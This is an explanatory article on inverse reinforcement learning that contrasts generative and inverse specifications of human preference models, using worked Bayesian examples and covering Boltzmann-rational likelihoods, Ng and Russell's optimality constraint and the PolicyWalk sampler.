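# Generative and inverse specifications of human preference models in inverse reinforcement learning

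## Background on inferring preferences from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from a record of its behaviour. It reverses reinforcement learning, in which a designer supplies a reward function that scores each situation or action, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns a high total score. IRL starts from the behaviour and infers the reward function. Stuart Russell posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). In 2000, he and Andrew Ng formalised it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They had two uses in mind, teaching a machine a skill by demonstration and finding out what a natural system is optimising.

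Most adults can drive, but hardly any could write down how they trade speed against safety and comfort. Abbeel and Ng used driving as an example for that reason in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a motorway merge. A self-driving car on the slip road has to join a busy lane, and whether the human driver of the nearest car in that lane will slow down to leave a gap depends on her preferences. An engineer could try to write her reward function by hand, giving plus one to any action near the junction that narrows the difference in speed between the two cars and minus one to any action that widens it. This rewards matching speeds but leaves out the distance the merging car should keep from the vehicles in front and behind, and every such addition has to be weighted against all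 the others. IRL instead starts from recordings of real drivers and looks for the reward function that explains their behaviour.

Arora and Doshi repeat Russell's argument for inferring a reward instead of simply copying or forecasting the driving. Even a small change in how the car responds to its controls can make a copied rule of behaviour useless, but what the driver wants stays the same, and a system can use it to plan afresh. Steinhardt and Evans note in an essay on the pitfalls of IRL that Russell and others have also proposed the method as a way for very capable machines to learn human values. Mistakes in the inference would have more serious consequences in that setting.

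### States, actions and rewards

Most work on IRL describes the observed agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts, $\langle S, A, T, R, \gamma \rangle$. $S$ is the set of states. A state $s$ is a full description of the situation at one moment, here the positions and speeds of the cars. $A$ is the set of actions, such as braking, holding speed or accelerating. The transition function $T(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that this probability depends only on the present state and action. The reward function $R(s,a)$ assigns a number to taking $a$ in $s$ (in some papers it depends on the state alone, or on the next state too). The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward three steps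 away counts for about 73% as much as an immediate one.

A policy $\pi$ is a rule for acting. It maps each state to an action or, more generally, to a probability for each action, $\pi(a \mid s)$. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, first define the term broadly enough to let a policy draw on the whole past, then narrow it to rules that depend only on the current state and do not change over time. Writers on IRL mostly use the narrow sense. The value of a policy from a starting state is the discounted reward that it can be expected to collect:

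$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0, \pi\right]$$

An optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state. We write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards.

In IRL, the reward function $R$ represents the person's preferences, as the utility function $U$ does in decision theory. Neither function is observed directly. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, treat IRL as a case of preference elicitation, an established problem in statistics, and define the agent's utility as the discounted sum of its rewards. They note that utility can be defined in other ways. For example, someone who gathers gold coins in a maze full of traps might have a utility equal to the logarithm of the number of coins she gets out with, and zero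 if she never gets out. This is a valid preference, but it is not a running total of rewards.

### Everything but the reward

Remove $R$ from the MDP and what is left, usually written $\mathcal{M} \setminus R$, is half of the input to IRL. The other half is behaviour, typically a set $\mathcal{D}$ of trajectories, each of them a sequence of states and the actions taken in them:

$$\tau = \big((s_0,a_0),(s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_n,a_n)\big)$$

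Arora and Doshi define the task as finding the reward function $\hat{R}$ that best explains $\mathcal{D}$. In the motorway case, the learner has the layout of the road, the physics of the cars and the recordings, and lacks only the driver's priorities. The problem statement has changed little since 2000. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) again assumes a known transition function, an unknown reward and a dataset of expert trajectories, and seeks a reward under which the expert's policy is optimal.

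Searching over every possible reward function is infeasible in all but tiny problems, so researchers usually restrict the function's form. A common choice is a weighted sum of features, $R(s,a) = w^{\top}\phi(s,a)$, where the designer chooses the features $\phi$ (such as speed or distance to the car in front) and only the weights $w$ are unknown. In an early and well-known application, researchers learned an expert helicopter operator's preferences over 24 such features from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter to fly advanced manoeuvres. If the driver cares about something that is not among the features, however, no setting of the weights can express it.

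In the standard inverse reinforcement learning problem, an observation is a state paired with an action, such as a car's position and the angle of its steering wheel, both logged by instruments. Clicks and scrolling can also serve as actions, with the contents of the screen as the state. More broadly, any evidence about preferences can count as an observation, including a choice between two options or a statement of what someone wants. But raw recordings rarely come as state-action pairs. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video of two co-pilots in which the frames show only part of the cockpit and jump forward in time, and an action may be as slight as a nod. If someone attacks one of the pilots and he hits back by reflex, it is unclear whether the blow is an action that reveals his values or an involuntary movement, like a sneeze. Software that sorts the footage into actions has to classify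 the blow one way or the other, which builds a contestable assumption about the pilot's mind into the data before any inference about rewards begins.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

"Best explains" is vague, and probability theory offers one way to make it exact. The designer begins with a prior $P(R)$, which says how probable each candidate reward function is before any evidence. The likelihood $P(\mathcal{D} \mid R)$ says how probable the observed behaviour would be if $R$ were what the person wanted. The posterior $P(R \mid \mathcal{D})$ is the probability of each candidate once the evidence is in, and Bayes' rule connects the three:

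$$P(R \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{P(\mathcal{D} \mid R)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'} P(\mathcal{D} \mid R')\,P(R')}$$

The denominator sums over all the candidates so that the posterior probabilities add up to one. Ramachandran and Amir brought this scheme to IRL in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method returns a distribution over reward functions, whereas other methods return a single best guess.

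A small example with invented numbers shows the machinery at work. Suppose that the driver in the lane is either courteous, and wants to let others in, or hurried, and wants above all to get home. The designer thinks both equally likely. She also assumes that a courteous driver brakes for a merging car 80% of the time and a hurried one 30% of the time. The driver brakes. The posterior probability that she is courteous is

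$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} \approx 0.73$$

If the driver brakes again at the next junction, and the two choices are independent given what she wants, the probability that she is courteous rises to about 0.88. The prior matters most when there is little evidence. If the designer had initially believed that only one driver in ten is courteous, the first braking would have raised the probability from 0.10 to about 0.23. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues consider this influence of the prior an advantage of Bayesian methods in reinforcement learning generally, because it prevents a few data points from shifting an estimate too far.

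For a whole trajectory the likelihood is a product with two factors for each step, one for the person's choice and one for the world's response:

$$P(\mathcal{D} \mid R) = \prod_t \pi_R(a_t \mid s_t)\; T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Here $\pi_R$ is the policy that the designer attributes to a person whose reward function is $R$. The transition factors are the same for every candidate reward, so they cancel from the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule, as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis prove in a more general setting. The data then bear on the reward only through $\pi_R$, though the physics of the road still has an indirect effect, because which moves are good under $R$ depends on how the cars respond. The calculation can also require a lot of computation. Steinhardt and Evans take $\pi_R$ to be the optimal policy for $R$, usually with some noise added, and finding that policy means solving a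 planning problem for each candidate, so most work in the field uses approximations.

### Why behaviour is not enough

The recordings do not supply $\pi_R$, so the designer has to assume it, and the conclusion drawn from the same footage can depend entirely on that assumption. In the braking example, with the same even prior, the designer might instead assume that hurried drivers follow too closely, misjudge the gap ahead and have to brake 60% of the time, while courteous drivers hang back and brake only 20% of the time. Braking then makes it 75% probable that the driver is hurried. If the designer assumes that the driver never saw the merging car and braked for some unrelated reason, so that braking is equally likely for both types, the observation gives no information about her preferences and the prior is unchanged.

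Researchers have written more about another, milder difficulty, which remains even when everyone agrees on how people act. Suppose the driver is perfectly rational. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including hers, so it is consistent with anything she might do. Doubling all the rewards, or adding a constant to them, does not change the optimal policy. Ng and Russell noticed this degeneracy at the start, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit Russell's 1998 paper with the point that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since a planner given doubled rewards makes the same choices. A sensible prior can rule out the all-zero function.

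Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an algorithm needs a behavioural model of how a reward function and a policy are related to infer one from the other, and that the real relation between human preferences and human behaviour is very complex. In an example from Steinhardt and Evans, a woman walks from her house to a café that has already closed. If the designer has assumed that people know all the relevant facts, IRL will infer that she wanted a walk, because nobody who knew the café was closed would go there for coffee. If the model allows for ignorance, IRL can infer that she wanted coffee. Observing her more closely would not help, because her beliefs are as hidden as her preferences.

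In Steinhardt and Evans's other example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper. Each day she can work, for a utility of −1, or wait, for a utility of 0. Once she does the work, she receives a reward $R$, minus a tiny penalty that grows with delay. The learner must infer $R$. A fully rational Alice would do the work on the first day or never, but the simulated Alice waits until the last possible day, as many people would. Steinhardt and Evans ran Bayesian inference on her choices under two assumptions. One was that she acts optimally apart from an unknown amount of random noise, a typical assumption in IRL. The other allowed for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give immediate effort so much weight that one keeps putting things off.

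After six days of waiting, inference under the assumption of noisy optimality gave high confidence that Alice did not care about the paper, with $R$ smaller than the cost of the work. When she then finished it, the estimate of $R$ after nine days of evidence returned to roughly its value before the first day, because the model could explain the whole sequence only by treating her as very noisy. When the model allowed for procrastination, inference never gave high confidence that she did not care. The designers of this toy problem knew which human failing to allow for, but real people have many possible failings, and nobody has a complete list. Mindermann and Armstrong argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that observation alone cannot determine the preferences of an agent whose rationality is unknown.

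In IRL, a model of human preferences has to specify, as well as what a person might want, which actions were open to her, what she knew, how far ahead she was planning and how reliably she does what serves her ends. A designer who leaves out one of these other parts still makes an assumption about it, usually that the person had full information and made no systematic mistakes.

A designer can write down such an account in two ways. She can state how people with given preferences tend to behave, add a prior, and infer the preferences by Bayes' rule, as in the motorway example. Or she can directly specify a rule that takes in behaviour and returns probabilities for preferences. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, raised this choice with Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, in a forum exchange beneath Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*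 (2016). The question is whether to specify the link from preferences to behaviour or from behaviour to preferences, and what depends on that choice.

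## The two specifications defined and compared

In a *generative specification*, the designer writes down a prior $P(U)$ over preferences $U$ and a likelihood $P(O \mid U)$ for observations $O$. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior $P(U \mid O)$. In an *inverse specification*, the designer writes down $P(U \mid O)$ directly, or trains a model to output it, without stating a prior or a likelihood.

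Suppose a system has to judge whether a guest likes tea, and its only evidence is what the guest says. A designer working generatively assumes that 40% of people like tea, and that people report their taste truthfully 80% of the time whether they like it or not. (A commenter in the thread beneath Armstrong's post, jessicata, used these two numbers in an example about a drug.) Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{likes} \mid \text{“I like it”}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.4}{0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6} = \frac{8}{11} \approx 0.73$$

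$$P(\text{likes} \mid \text{“I don't”}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.4}{0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.6} = \frac{1}{7} \approx 0.14$$

A designer working in the inverse direction only has to specify 8/11 and 1/7, not how many people like tea or how honest they are. Any single report leads to the same conclusion in both systems.

In a realistic problem, each designer has more to write. The generative designer needs a list of candidate preferences, a prior over them and, for each candidate, the probability of each thing the person might do in each situation. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis put a prior on reward functions and, for each reward function, a distribution over policies. The policy then determines the probability of each action. Both the reward function and the policy are unknown, so they infer them together. If the discount factor is also unknown, they add a prior for it. The inverse designer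 needs a list of possible observations and, for each one, the probability of each candidate preference. The observations must include the circumstances, because accepting tea when coffee is also available is better evidence of a preference for tea than accepting it when there is nothing else to drink.

### One joint distribution

Both specifications describe parts of one object, the joint distribution $P(U, O)$, which gives the probability of each combination of preference and observation. For tea it has four cells:

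| | Says "I like it" | Says "I don't" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes tea | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Dislikes tea | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Total | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1.00 |

The rules of probability allow two ways of building this table:

$$P(U, O) = P(U)\,P(O \mid U) = P(O)\,P(U \mid O)$$

The generative designer starts from the row totals, 0.40 and 0.60, and splits each row using her assumption about truthfulness. One could also start from the column totals, 0.44 and 0.56, and split each column. The inverse specification gives the proportions for splitting the columns (8 to 3 on the left, 1 to 6 on the right) but not the column totals, which make up $P(O)$, the overall probability of each observation. Without these totals, one cannot fill in the table.

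Anyone who learns that 44% of guests say "I like it" can combine that figure with the inverse specification to recover the prior:

$$0.44 \times \frac{8}{11} + 0.56 \times \frac{1}{7} = 0.32 + 0.08 = 0.40$$

But the 0.44 must come from outside the two posteriors. If 90% of guests instead say they like tea, the same posteriors imply that about 67% like it, that guests who like it say so 98% of the time, and that guests who dislike it claim to like it 74% of the time. The inverse specification fits this much less honest population as well as it fits the mostly honest one in the table, so it cannot predict what a guest will say or how often guests who dislike tea will claim to like it.

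With $k$ candidate preferences and $m$ possible observations, the joint distribution has $km$ cells that sum to one, so it takes $km - 1$ numbers to fix it. An unrestricted generative specification has exactly that many, with $k - 1$ for the prior and $m - 1$ for each of the $k$ candidates. An inverse specification has $m(k-1)$, which leaves out the $m - 1$ numbers needed to state $P(O)$. In the tea example, the joint distribution takes three numbers and the inverse specification has two. The generative designer also used two, but only because she assumed that people who like tea and people who dislike it are equally truthful.

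The prior and the inverse specification are sometimes enough to work out the generative specification. In the tea case, the only weight $q$ that satisfies $\frac{8}{11}q + \frac{1}{7}(1-q) = 0.4$ is 0.44. When there are more kinds of observation than candidate preferences, many sets of weights can fit the prior, so it no longer determines what people will do.

The simplest inverse specification, which came up in the thread, is the rule that anything people say about their preferences is true. For tea, this replaces 8/11 and 1/7 with 1 and 0. Christiano called the rule an ad hoc algorithm for making inferences from what people say, and thought that adopting it basically meant giving up on the Bayesian approach. A generative designer can get the same values by assuming that people never misreport. But with her prior of 0.4, she must also expect 40% of guests to say they like tea, and if nearly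 all of them do, she knows she has made a mistake. A designer who uses only the inverse rule makes no prediction about what guests will say, so their answers can't contradict her.

### Several reports

Suppose the guest gives several reports, on different occasions, and that they are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the guest likes tea, one report tells us nothing more about the next. The generative designer can then multiply likelihoods and needs no new numbers. After two reports of "I like it", the posterior is

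$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.8^2}{0.4 \times 0.8^2 + 0.6 \times 0.2^2} = \frac{0.256}{0.280} = \frac{32}{35} \approx 0.91$$

The prior odds that the guest likes tea are 2 to 3. Each "I like it" multiplies the odds by four, and each "I don't" divides them by four. If the guest says each once, the posterior returns to 0.4.

An inverse specification in the form of an unrestricted table needs a separate entry for each possible sequence of reports. There are four sequences of two reports, 1,024 sequences of ten, and $2^n$ sequences of $n$. Nor can the designer build the longer table from the entries she already has for a single report. Under conditional independence, the rule for combining two posteriors is

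$$P(U \mid O_1, O_2) \propto \frac{P(U \mid O_1)\,P(U \mid O_2)}{P(U)}$$

and the prior appears in the denominator, because each posterior already contains it and it should count only once. If she guessed that the prior was even, she would get 64/73, or about 0.88, after two reports of "I like it", instead of 0.91.

She does not have to use an unrestricted table. If she decides that the order of the reports is irrelevant, ten reports need only 11 entries. She could also write the log of the odds as a starting value plus a fixed amount for each "I like it" and minus the same amount for each "I don't". This formula takes two numbers, as many as the generative designer used, and with the right two it reproduces the generative designer's posteriors exactly. But she would have to know that the formula is right, and it follows from conditional independence, which is an assumption about how people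 produce reports and so belongs to the likelihood.

The assumption may be false. A polite guest who has told one host that she likes tea will probably tell the next host the same, whether or not she likes it. In the extreme case, the second report always repeats the first, so it adds no information and the posterior should stay at 8/11. A designer using a generative specification who suspects this has to change the likelihood, for instance by adding a probability that people repeat themselves, and Bayes' rule then gives the revised posterior for every sequence of reports. With an unrestricted table, the designer has to work out the correction for each sequence herself.

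### When a direct rule contradicts the prior

A designer who writes a direct rule can choose the probability for each possible answer separately. Suppose she believes that 40% of people like tea, but her rule gives a probability of 0.9 that a guest likes tea after "I like it" and 0.6 after "I don't", perhaps because she thinks guests often refuse out of modesty. Either number might be defensible alone, but no generative model with a prior of 0.4 can produce both, however honest or dishonest people are. The designer will be at least 60% confident that the guest likes tea whatever the guest says, so she has no reason to be only 40% confident beforehand.

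The general condition comes from adding up the joint distribution over all the observations:

$$P(U) = \sum_{O} P(O)\,P(U \mid O)$$

The prior must be an average of the posteriors, weighted by the probability of each observation. An average cannot lie outside the range of the numbers being averaged, so posteriors of 0.9 and 0.6 are compatible only with priors between 0.6 and 0.9. With a prior of 0.7, for example, these posteriors imply that a third of guests say "I like it". With three or more candidate preferences, the same weights must produce the prior for every candidate.

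The condition is also sufficient. If some weights average the posteriors to the prior, then $P(O)\,P(U \mid O)/P(U)$ is a valid likelihood, and Bayes' rule returns the designer's original posteriors. Economists use the same fact to study persuasion. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion*, a prosecutor chooses what evidence to show a rational judge. Bayes' rule restricts only the average of the judge's posterior beliefs, so the prosecutor can still raise the chance of a conviction. The weights $P(O)$ are specific to one way of gathering evidence and can change if the observer's actions affect what people report.

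The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* names this condition in its title and illustrates it with witch trials. Spee, a confessor to many of the accused, saw that if a denounced woman fled, the court took it as proof of guilt, and if she stayed, the court concluded that the devil had held her back. Anyone who followed a single trial would hear only one of these arguments and might find it plausible. The tea rule of 0.9 and 0.6 has the same flaw, because both answers count as evidence that the guest likes tea.

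An inverse specification with no stated prior cannot conflict with one, so a designer who wrote 0.9 and 0.6 could reply that a prior of 0.4 was never her considered view. That reply is harder to sustain once the rule covers records of different lengths, because the entry for a guest who has said nothing is a prior, whatever the designer calls it. The later entries also constrain one another. The posterior after one "I like it" must be a weighted average of the two posteriors that can follow it. Here, 8/11 is the average of 32/35 (after another "I like it") and 2/5 (after "I don't"), with weights of 7/11 and 4/11. Bayes' rule guarantees this at every step, but a designer who fills in the table by hand has to check it herself.

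### From reports to choices

The tea rule can be written briefly either way because a report is a single yes or no. Choices between options carry more information, and it is harder to state directly what each one reveals. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, studied how ordinary people infer preferences from choices. In their opening example, a diner picks a boxed lunch with an aubergine sandwich and a cookie over two others, one with turkey and cake, the other with tuna and an apple. An observer has to infer whether she wanted the sandwich or the cookie.

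Jern and colleagues compare two accounts of how an observer might infer someone's preferences from a choice. In the first, as in a generative specification, the observer has a model of how preferences lead to choices and inverts it with Bayes' rule. Their version of the model adds up the utilities of the items in each box and makes boxes with higher totals more likely to be chosen. In the second, as in an inverse specification, the observer infers preferences directly from features of the choice. These might include the number of items in the chosen box, the number the diner passed up, and whether any other box had the same sandwich. Social psychologists had proposed several theories of this kind since the 1960s, but none included a complete list of the relevant features or a rule for resolving conflicts between them. Jern and colleagues attribute both gaps to the difficulty of describing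 the inference directly.

One of their experiments used a conflict of this kind, which the psychologist Newtson had tested in 1974. Lee chooses a bag with candies X and A over two other bags, one with B and C and one with D and E. Rachel chooses a bag with only X over two other bags, one with C and one with E. The task is to judge who likes X more. Rachel could only have wanted her bag for X, which suggests that she does, but Lee gave up more candy, which suggests the opposite. Newtson's principles covered both considerations but didn't rank them, so they couldn't explain his result. The generative model slightly favours Rachel. If X is as good as any candy can be, no single candy can beat Rachel's bag, but two well-liked candies could still beat Lee's. A strong liking for X therefore makes her choice more predictable than his. Participants also favoured Rachel.

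In another experiment, 43 students ranked 47 choices by how strongly each suggested a preference for candy X. They treated choosing X alone over a bag of four other candies as strong evidence, and choosing a bag of four that included X over a single other candy as weak evidence. The rank correlation between the model's ordering and the average human ordering was 0.98. When Jern and colleagues ordered the choices by likelihood alone, without dividing by how probable each choice was overall, the correlation fell to −0.51. For most participants, a rival model that summed weighted features needed at least four features to match the generative model. For 13 of the 41 participants in the analysis, it could not do better than the generative model even with all ten features.

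The result was less clear when electric shocks replaced the candies and another 42 students judged which shocks a person could tolerate. For 21 of 39 participants, some single feature fitted their judgements better than the generative model did, though the best feature varied between participants. Jern and colleagues brainstormed the list of features themselves, so a better list might have done better. A close match with human judgement also does not make an inference correct. Still, the study shows that a few assumptions about choice can produce results that a designer might need many separate rules to specify directly.

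### Generative and discriminative classifiers

Machine learning has long made a version of this distinction in classification, the task of assigning a label to an input, such as "spam" to an email. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) defines a generative classifier as one that models the joint probability of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ and then uses Bayes' rule to find $p(y \mid x)$. A discriminative classifier models $p(y \mid x)$ directly, or learns a map straight from inputs to labels. If preferences are the labels and observations are the inputs, these are the generative and inverse specifications, respectively. The word "generative" refers to sampling. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Bishop and Lasserre, 2007) explains that one can draw synthetic inputs from the joint distribution. In the tea example, one would first draw an imaginary guest's preference,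 with probability 0.4 that she likes tea, and then draw her report, which is truthful with probability 0.8.

Ng and Jordan compared naive Bayes, a generative classifier, with logistic regression, its discriminative counterpart. Naive Bayes treats the features of an input as conditionally independent given the label, as the tea model treats repeated reports. With $n$ yes-or-no features and two labels, it has $2n$ conditional probabilities and a prior. Logistic regression writes the log-odds of a label as a weighted sum of the features, the same form as the two-number rule for repeated reports. Ng and Jordan's results only partly supported the prevailing advice, from the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, to solve the classification problem directly and never solve a more general one as an intermediate step. With unlimited data, logistic regression makes no more errors than naive Bayes and may make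 fewer. But if enough of the features are informative, naive Bayes can approach the error rate it would have with unlimited data after a number of examples that grows with the logarithm of $n$, while logistic regression needs a number that grows in proportion to $n$. Experiments on 15 data sets supported the prediction that naive Bayes often does better with few examples and logistic regression does better with more.

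This result does not apply directly to preferences, because Ng and Jordan's classifiers learn from correctly labelled examples, and recordings of human behaviour do not include the person's true preferences. In classification terms, these recordings are unlabelled data, and Bishop and Lasserre show that a purely discriminative model cannot learn from unlabelled data. A network trained to output posteriors must therefore get its labels some other way, such as by simulation.

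Minka's (2005) formulation in *Discriminative models, not discriminative training* shows the reason most clearly. In his account, a discriminative model is also a model of the joint distribution, but it uses one set of parameters for $p(y \mid x)$ and an independent set for $p(x)$. A generative model uses the same parameters for both. Lasserre, Bishop and Minka (2006), in *Principled Hybrids of Generative and Discriminative Models*, treat the two as extremes of one family, with intermediate models in which the two sets of parameters are encouraged, but not required, to agree.

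Suppose 70% of a large group of guests say they like tea, where the generative designer expected 44%. In her model, the same parameters determine both the expected percentage and the inference from each report. If she keeps her assumption about truthfulness, she must conclude that about 83% of the group like tea, and the posterior after "I like it" rises from 0.73 to 0.95. In a discriminative model, only the separate parameters for $P(O)$ change, so the posterior stays at 0.73. Learning from the 70% is an advantage only if the generative designer revises the right assumption. She might instead keep her prior and conclude that many guests who dislike tea are being polite, and the posterior would then fall to 0.46.

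Bishop and Lasserre show both effects in a small experiment. They generated 200 points for each of two classes, labelled only two points per class, and fitted a model that assumed the classes were round when they were elongated. The purely generative version put the boundary between the classes at right angles to the correct one, because it fitted round shapes to all the unlabelled points. The purely discriminative version did not use those points, so it lost the information they held about the true shapes. A blend of the two classified new points best. Bishop and Lasserre argue that the extra freedom of a discriminative model would be a handicap if the generative model described reality perfectly, so any improvement it brings must come from errors in the generative model. Models of human behaviour certainly contain errors, so the direct approach deserves serious consideration, but without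 labels a designer cannot choose between the two approaches from the data alone.

### Other uses of the names

The word "inverse" in "inverse reinforcement learning" describes the problem, not how the designer specifies the link between behaviour and rewards. Bayesian IRL, as Ramachandran and Amir introduced it, uses a prior and a likelihood, so it is a generative specification of an inverse problem. So is the "inverse decision-making" of Jern and colleagues, which inverts a model of choice. Of the accounts they compare, the feature-based account is the inverse specification.

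"Generative" has another meaning in work on language models, where a reward model is usually a network that scores a language model's answers. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, call a reward model discriminative if it outputs only a number, and generative if it writes a critique from which the score follows. *RightDiff* (2026) also uses the term for models that write out a judgement before they commit to a preference. In the version that *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes, the model reads two answers, explains which is better and ends with a verdict of A or B. Each answer's reward is the log of the probability the model gives to the verdict for that answer. Such a model is called generative because it generates text, and its designer need not have stated a prior over anyone's preferences or a likelihood for their behaviour.

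The labels can even point in opposite directions. A common way to train a reward model that outputs only a number, as Liu and colleagues explain, is the Bradley–Terry objective. It compares the score of the answer that a human annotator preferred, $R(x^+)$, with the score of the answer she rejected, $R(x^-)$, through

$$\sigma\big(R(x^+) - R(x^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

and training adjusts the scores to make this quantity as large as possible across all the recorded comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, the expression is the probability that a person prefers $x^+$ to $x^-$, given the scores. That is a distribution over observations given preferences, so a reward model that this literature calls discriminative can learn its scores from the likelihood half of a generative specification.

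## The standard form in inverse reinforcement learning

IRL researchers nearly always work in the generative direction, from rewards to behaviour. In *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) list several accounts of behaviour used in the field, including ones in which people are rational apart from rare lapses and ones in which they are irrational in some known way. They point out that within Bayesian IRL, each account just gives a different likelihood. IRL methods differ in how strictly they assume optimal behaviour, whether they include a prior, and whether they return one reward function or a distribution over many.

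### Optimality as a constraint

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal, so a candidate reward function either passes or fails. In the simplest case, the learner knows the person's whole policy, there are finitely many states, and the reward depends only on the state. $R$ is then a list of numbers, one per state. Label the actions so that the policy takes $a_1$ everywhere, and let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition from Bellman's test of optimality. The policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads, on average, to states of higher value:

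$$P_{a_1} V^{\pi} \ge P_a V^{\pi} \quad \text{for every action } a$$

The inequality has to hold in every state. The values are a linear function of the rewards, $V^{\pi} = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, so the condition becomes

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0$$

The designer specifies a model of the world, assumes the demonstrator is optimal, and infers the set of all reward functions $R$ under which the observed policy is optimal. This set always includes the all-zero reward. To choose among these functions, Ng and Russell added a heuristic that favours the one that most clearly separates the observed policy from worse ones, and used linear programming to find it. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis object that this needs a good estimate of the policy, which is hard to get if the demonstrator rarely visits some states. In some environments, two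 actions are always equally good, so there is no gap between the best and second-best actions to maximise.

Used as a likelihood, the constraint gives zero probability to any suboptimal action. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between a left door and a right door, and there are two candidate reward functions: $R_A$, under which left is worth 1 and right is worth 0, and $R_B$, which reverses these values. When she goes left, the constraint eliminates $R_B$. If she later goes right by mistake, it eliminates $R_A$ as well, and Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero.

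### The Boltzmann likelihood

Ramachandran and Amir replaced the constraint with a graded likelihood. They assume that the expert is trying to maximise her total reward and follows a fixed policy, but that she sometimes chooses badly, and that costly mistakes are less likely than cheap ones. In its normalised form, the rule is

$$\pi_R(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

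where $Q^*$ is calculated for the reward function $R$. Someone who acts this way is called *Boltzmann-rational*, after a distribution in physics with the same form. The constant $\beta$ expresses how much confidence the designer has in the person's ability to pick good actions. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows the rule approaches the all-or-nothing constraint.

In the example of the two doors, let $\beta = 2$ and let the prior be even. Someone with reward $R_A$ goes left with probability

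$$\frac{e^{2 \times 1}}{e^{2 \times 1} + e^{2 \times 0}} = \frac{7.39}{8.39} \approx 0.88$$

and someone with reward $R_B$ goes left with probability 0.12. After one choice of the left door, the posterior probability of $R_A$ is therefore 0.88. Because the expert's policy is fixed, her choices are independent given her reward function, so each further choice of left multiplies the odds by $e^2$. After three, the odds are $e^6$, or about 403 to 1, and the posterior is about 0.998. The result depends heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.5$, three choices of left would raise the posterior only to 0.82.

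Ramachandran and Amir also suggest a uniform prior when the designer has no opinion about the rewards. When most states have rewards near zero, they suggest a Laplacian prior, which falls off exponentially as a reward moves away from zero. For problems with a few goal states, they suggest a beta distribution with peaks at high and low rewards. In simulated adventure games, where a state usually has a similar value whether a door is locked or unlocked, they used a prior that links the rewards of neighbouring states. With it, they recovered the true rewards significantly better than with priors that treated each state separately.

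Ramachandran and Amir prove that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case of their model. If the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function under that model with a Laplacian prior. The earlier method can be written as a generative specification from which the designer keeps only the peak of the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir warn that the peak can be a poor summary, because the posterior in IRL typically has several peaks. They also prove that a system that has to act minimizes its expected loss by planning with the mean of the posterior.

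### Running the inference

With two candidates, one can apply Bayes' rule by hand. A realistic reward function has a separate number for each state or feature, and there are far too many combinations to add up. Ramachandran and Amir therefore use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that move step by step through the possible answers and spend time at each in proportion to its posterior probability. Their sampler, PolicyWalk, starts from a random reward function $R$ and its optimal policy, then repeats four steps:

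1. Propose a new reward function $\tilde{R}$, a neighbour of $R$ on a fine grid of possible reward functions.
2. Solve for the action values under $\tilde{R}$. If the current policy is no longer optimal, repair it with a few rounds of planning, starting from the old policy.
3. Score the demonstrations by multiplying the prior probability of $\tilde{R}$ by the likelihood of the recorded actions.
4. Accept $\tilde{R}$ if its score is at least as high as that of $R$. Otherwise, accept it with probability equal to the new score divided by the old one, and stay at $R$ if it is rejected.

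After an initial stretch, which is usually discarded, the visited reward functions are samples from the posterior. The denominator of Bayes' rule is the same for both reward functions, so it cancels from the ratio and never has to be calculated.

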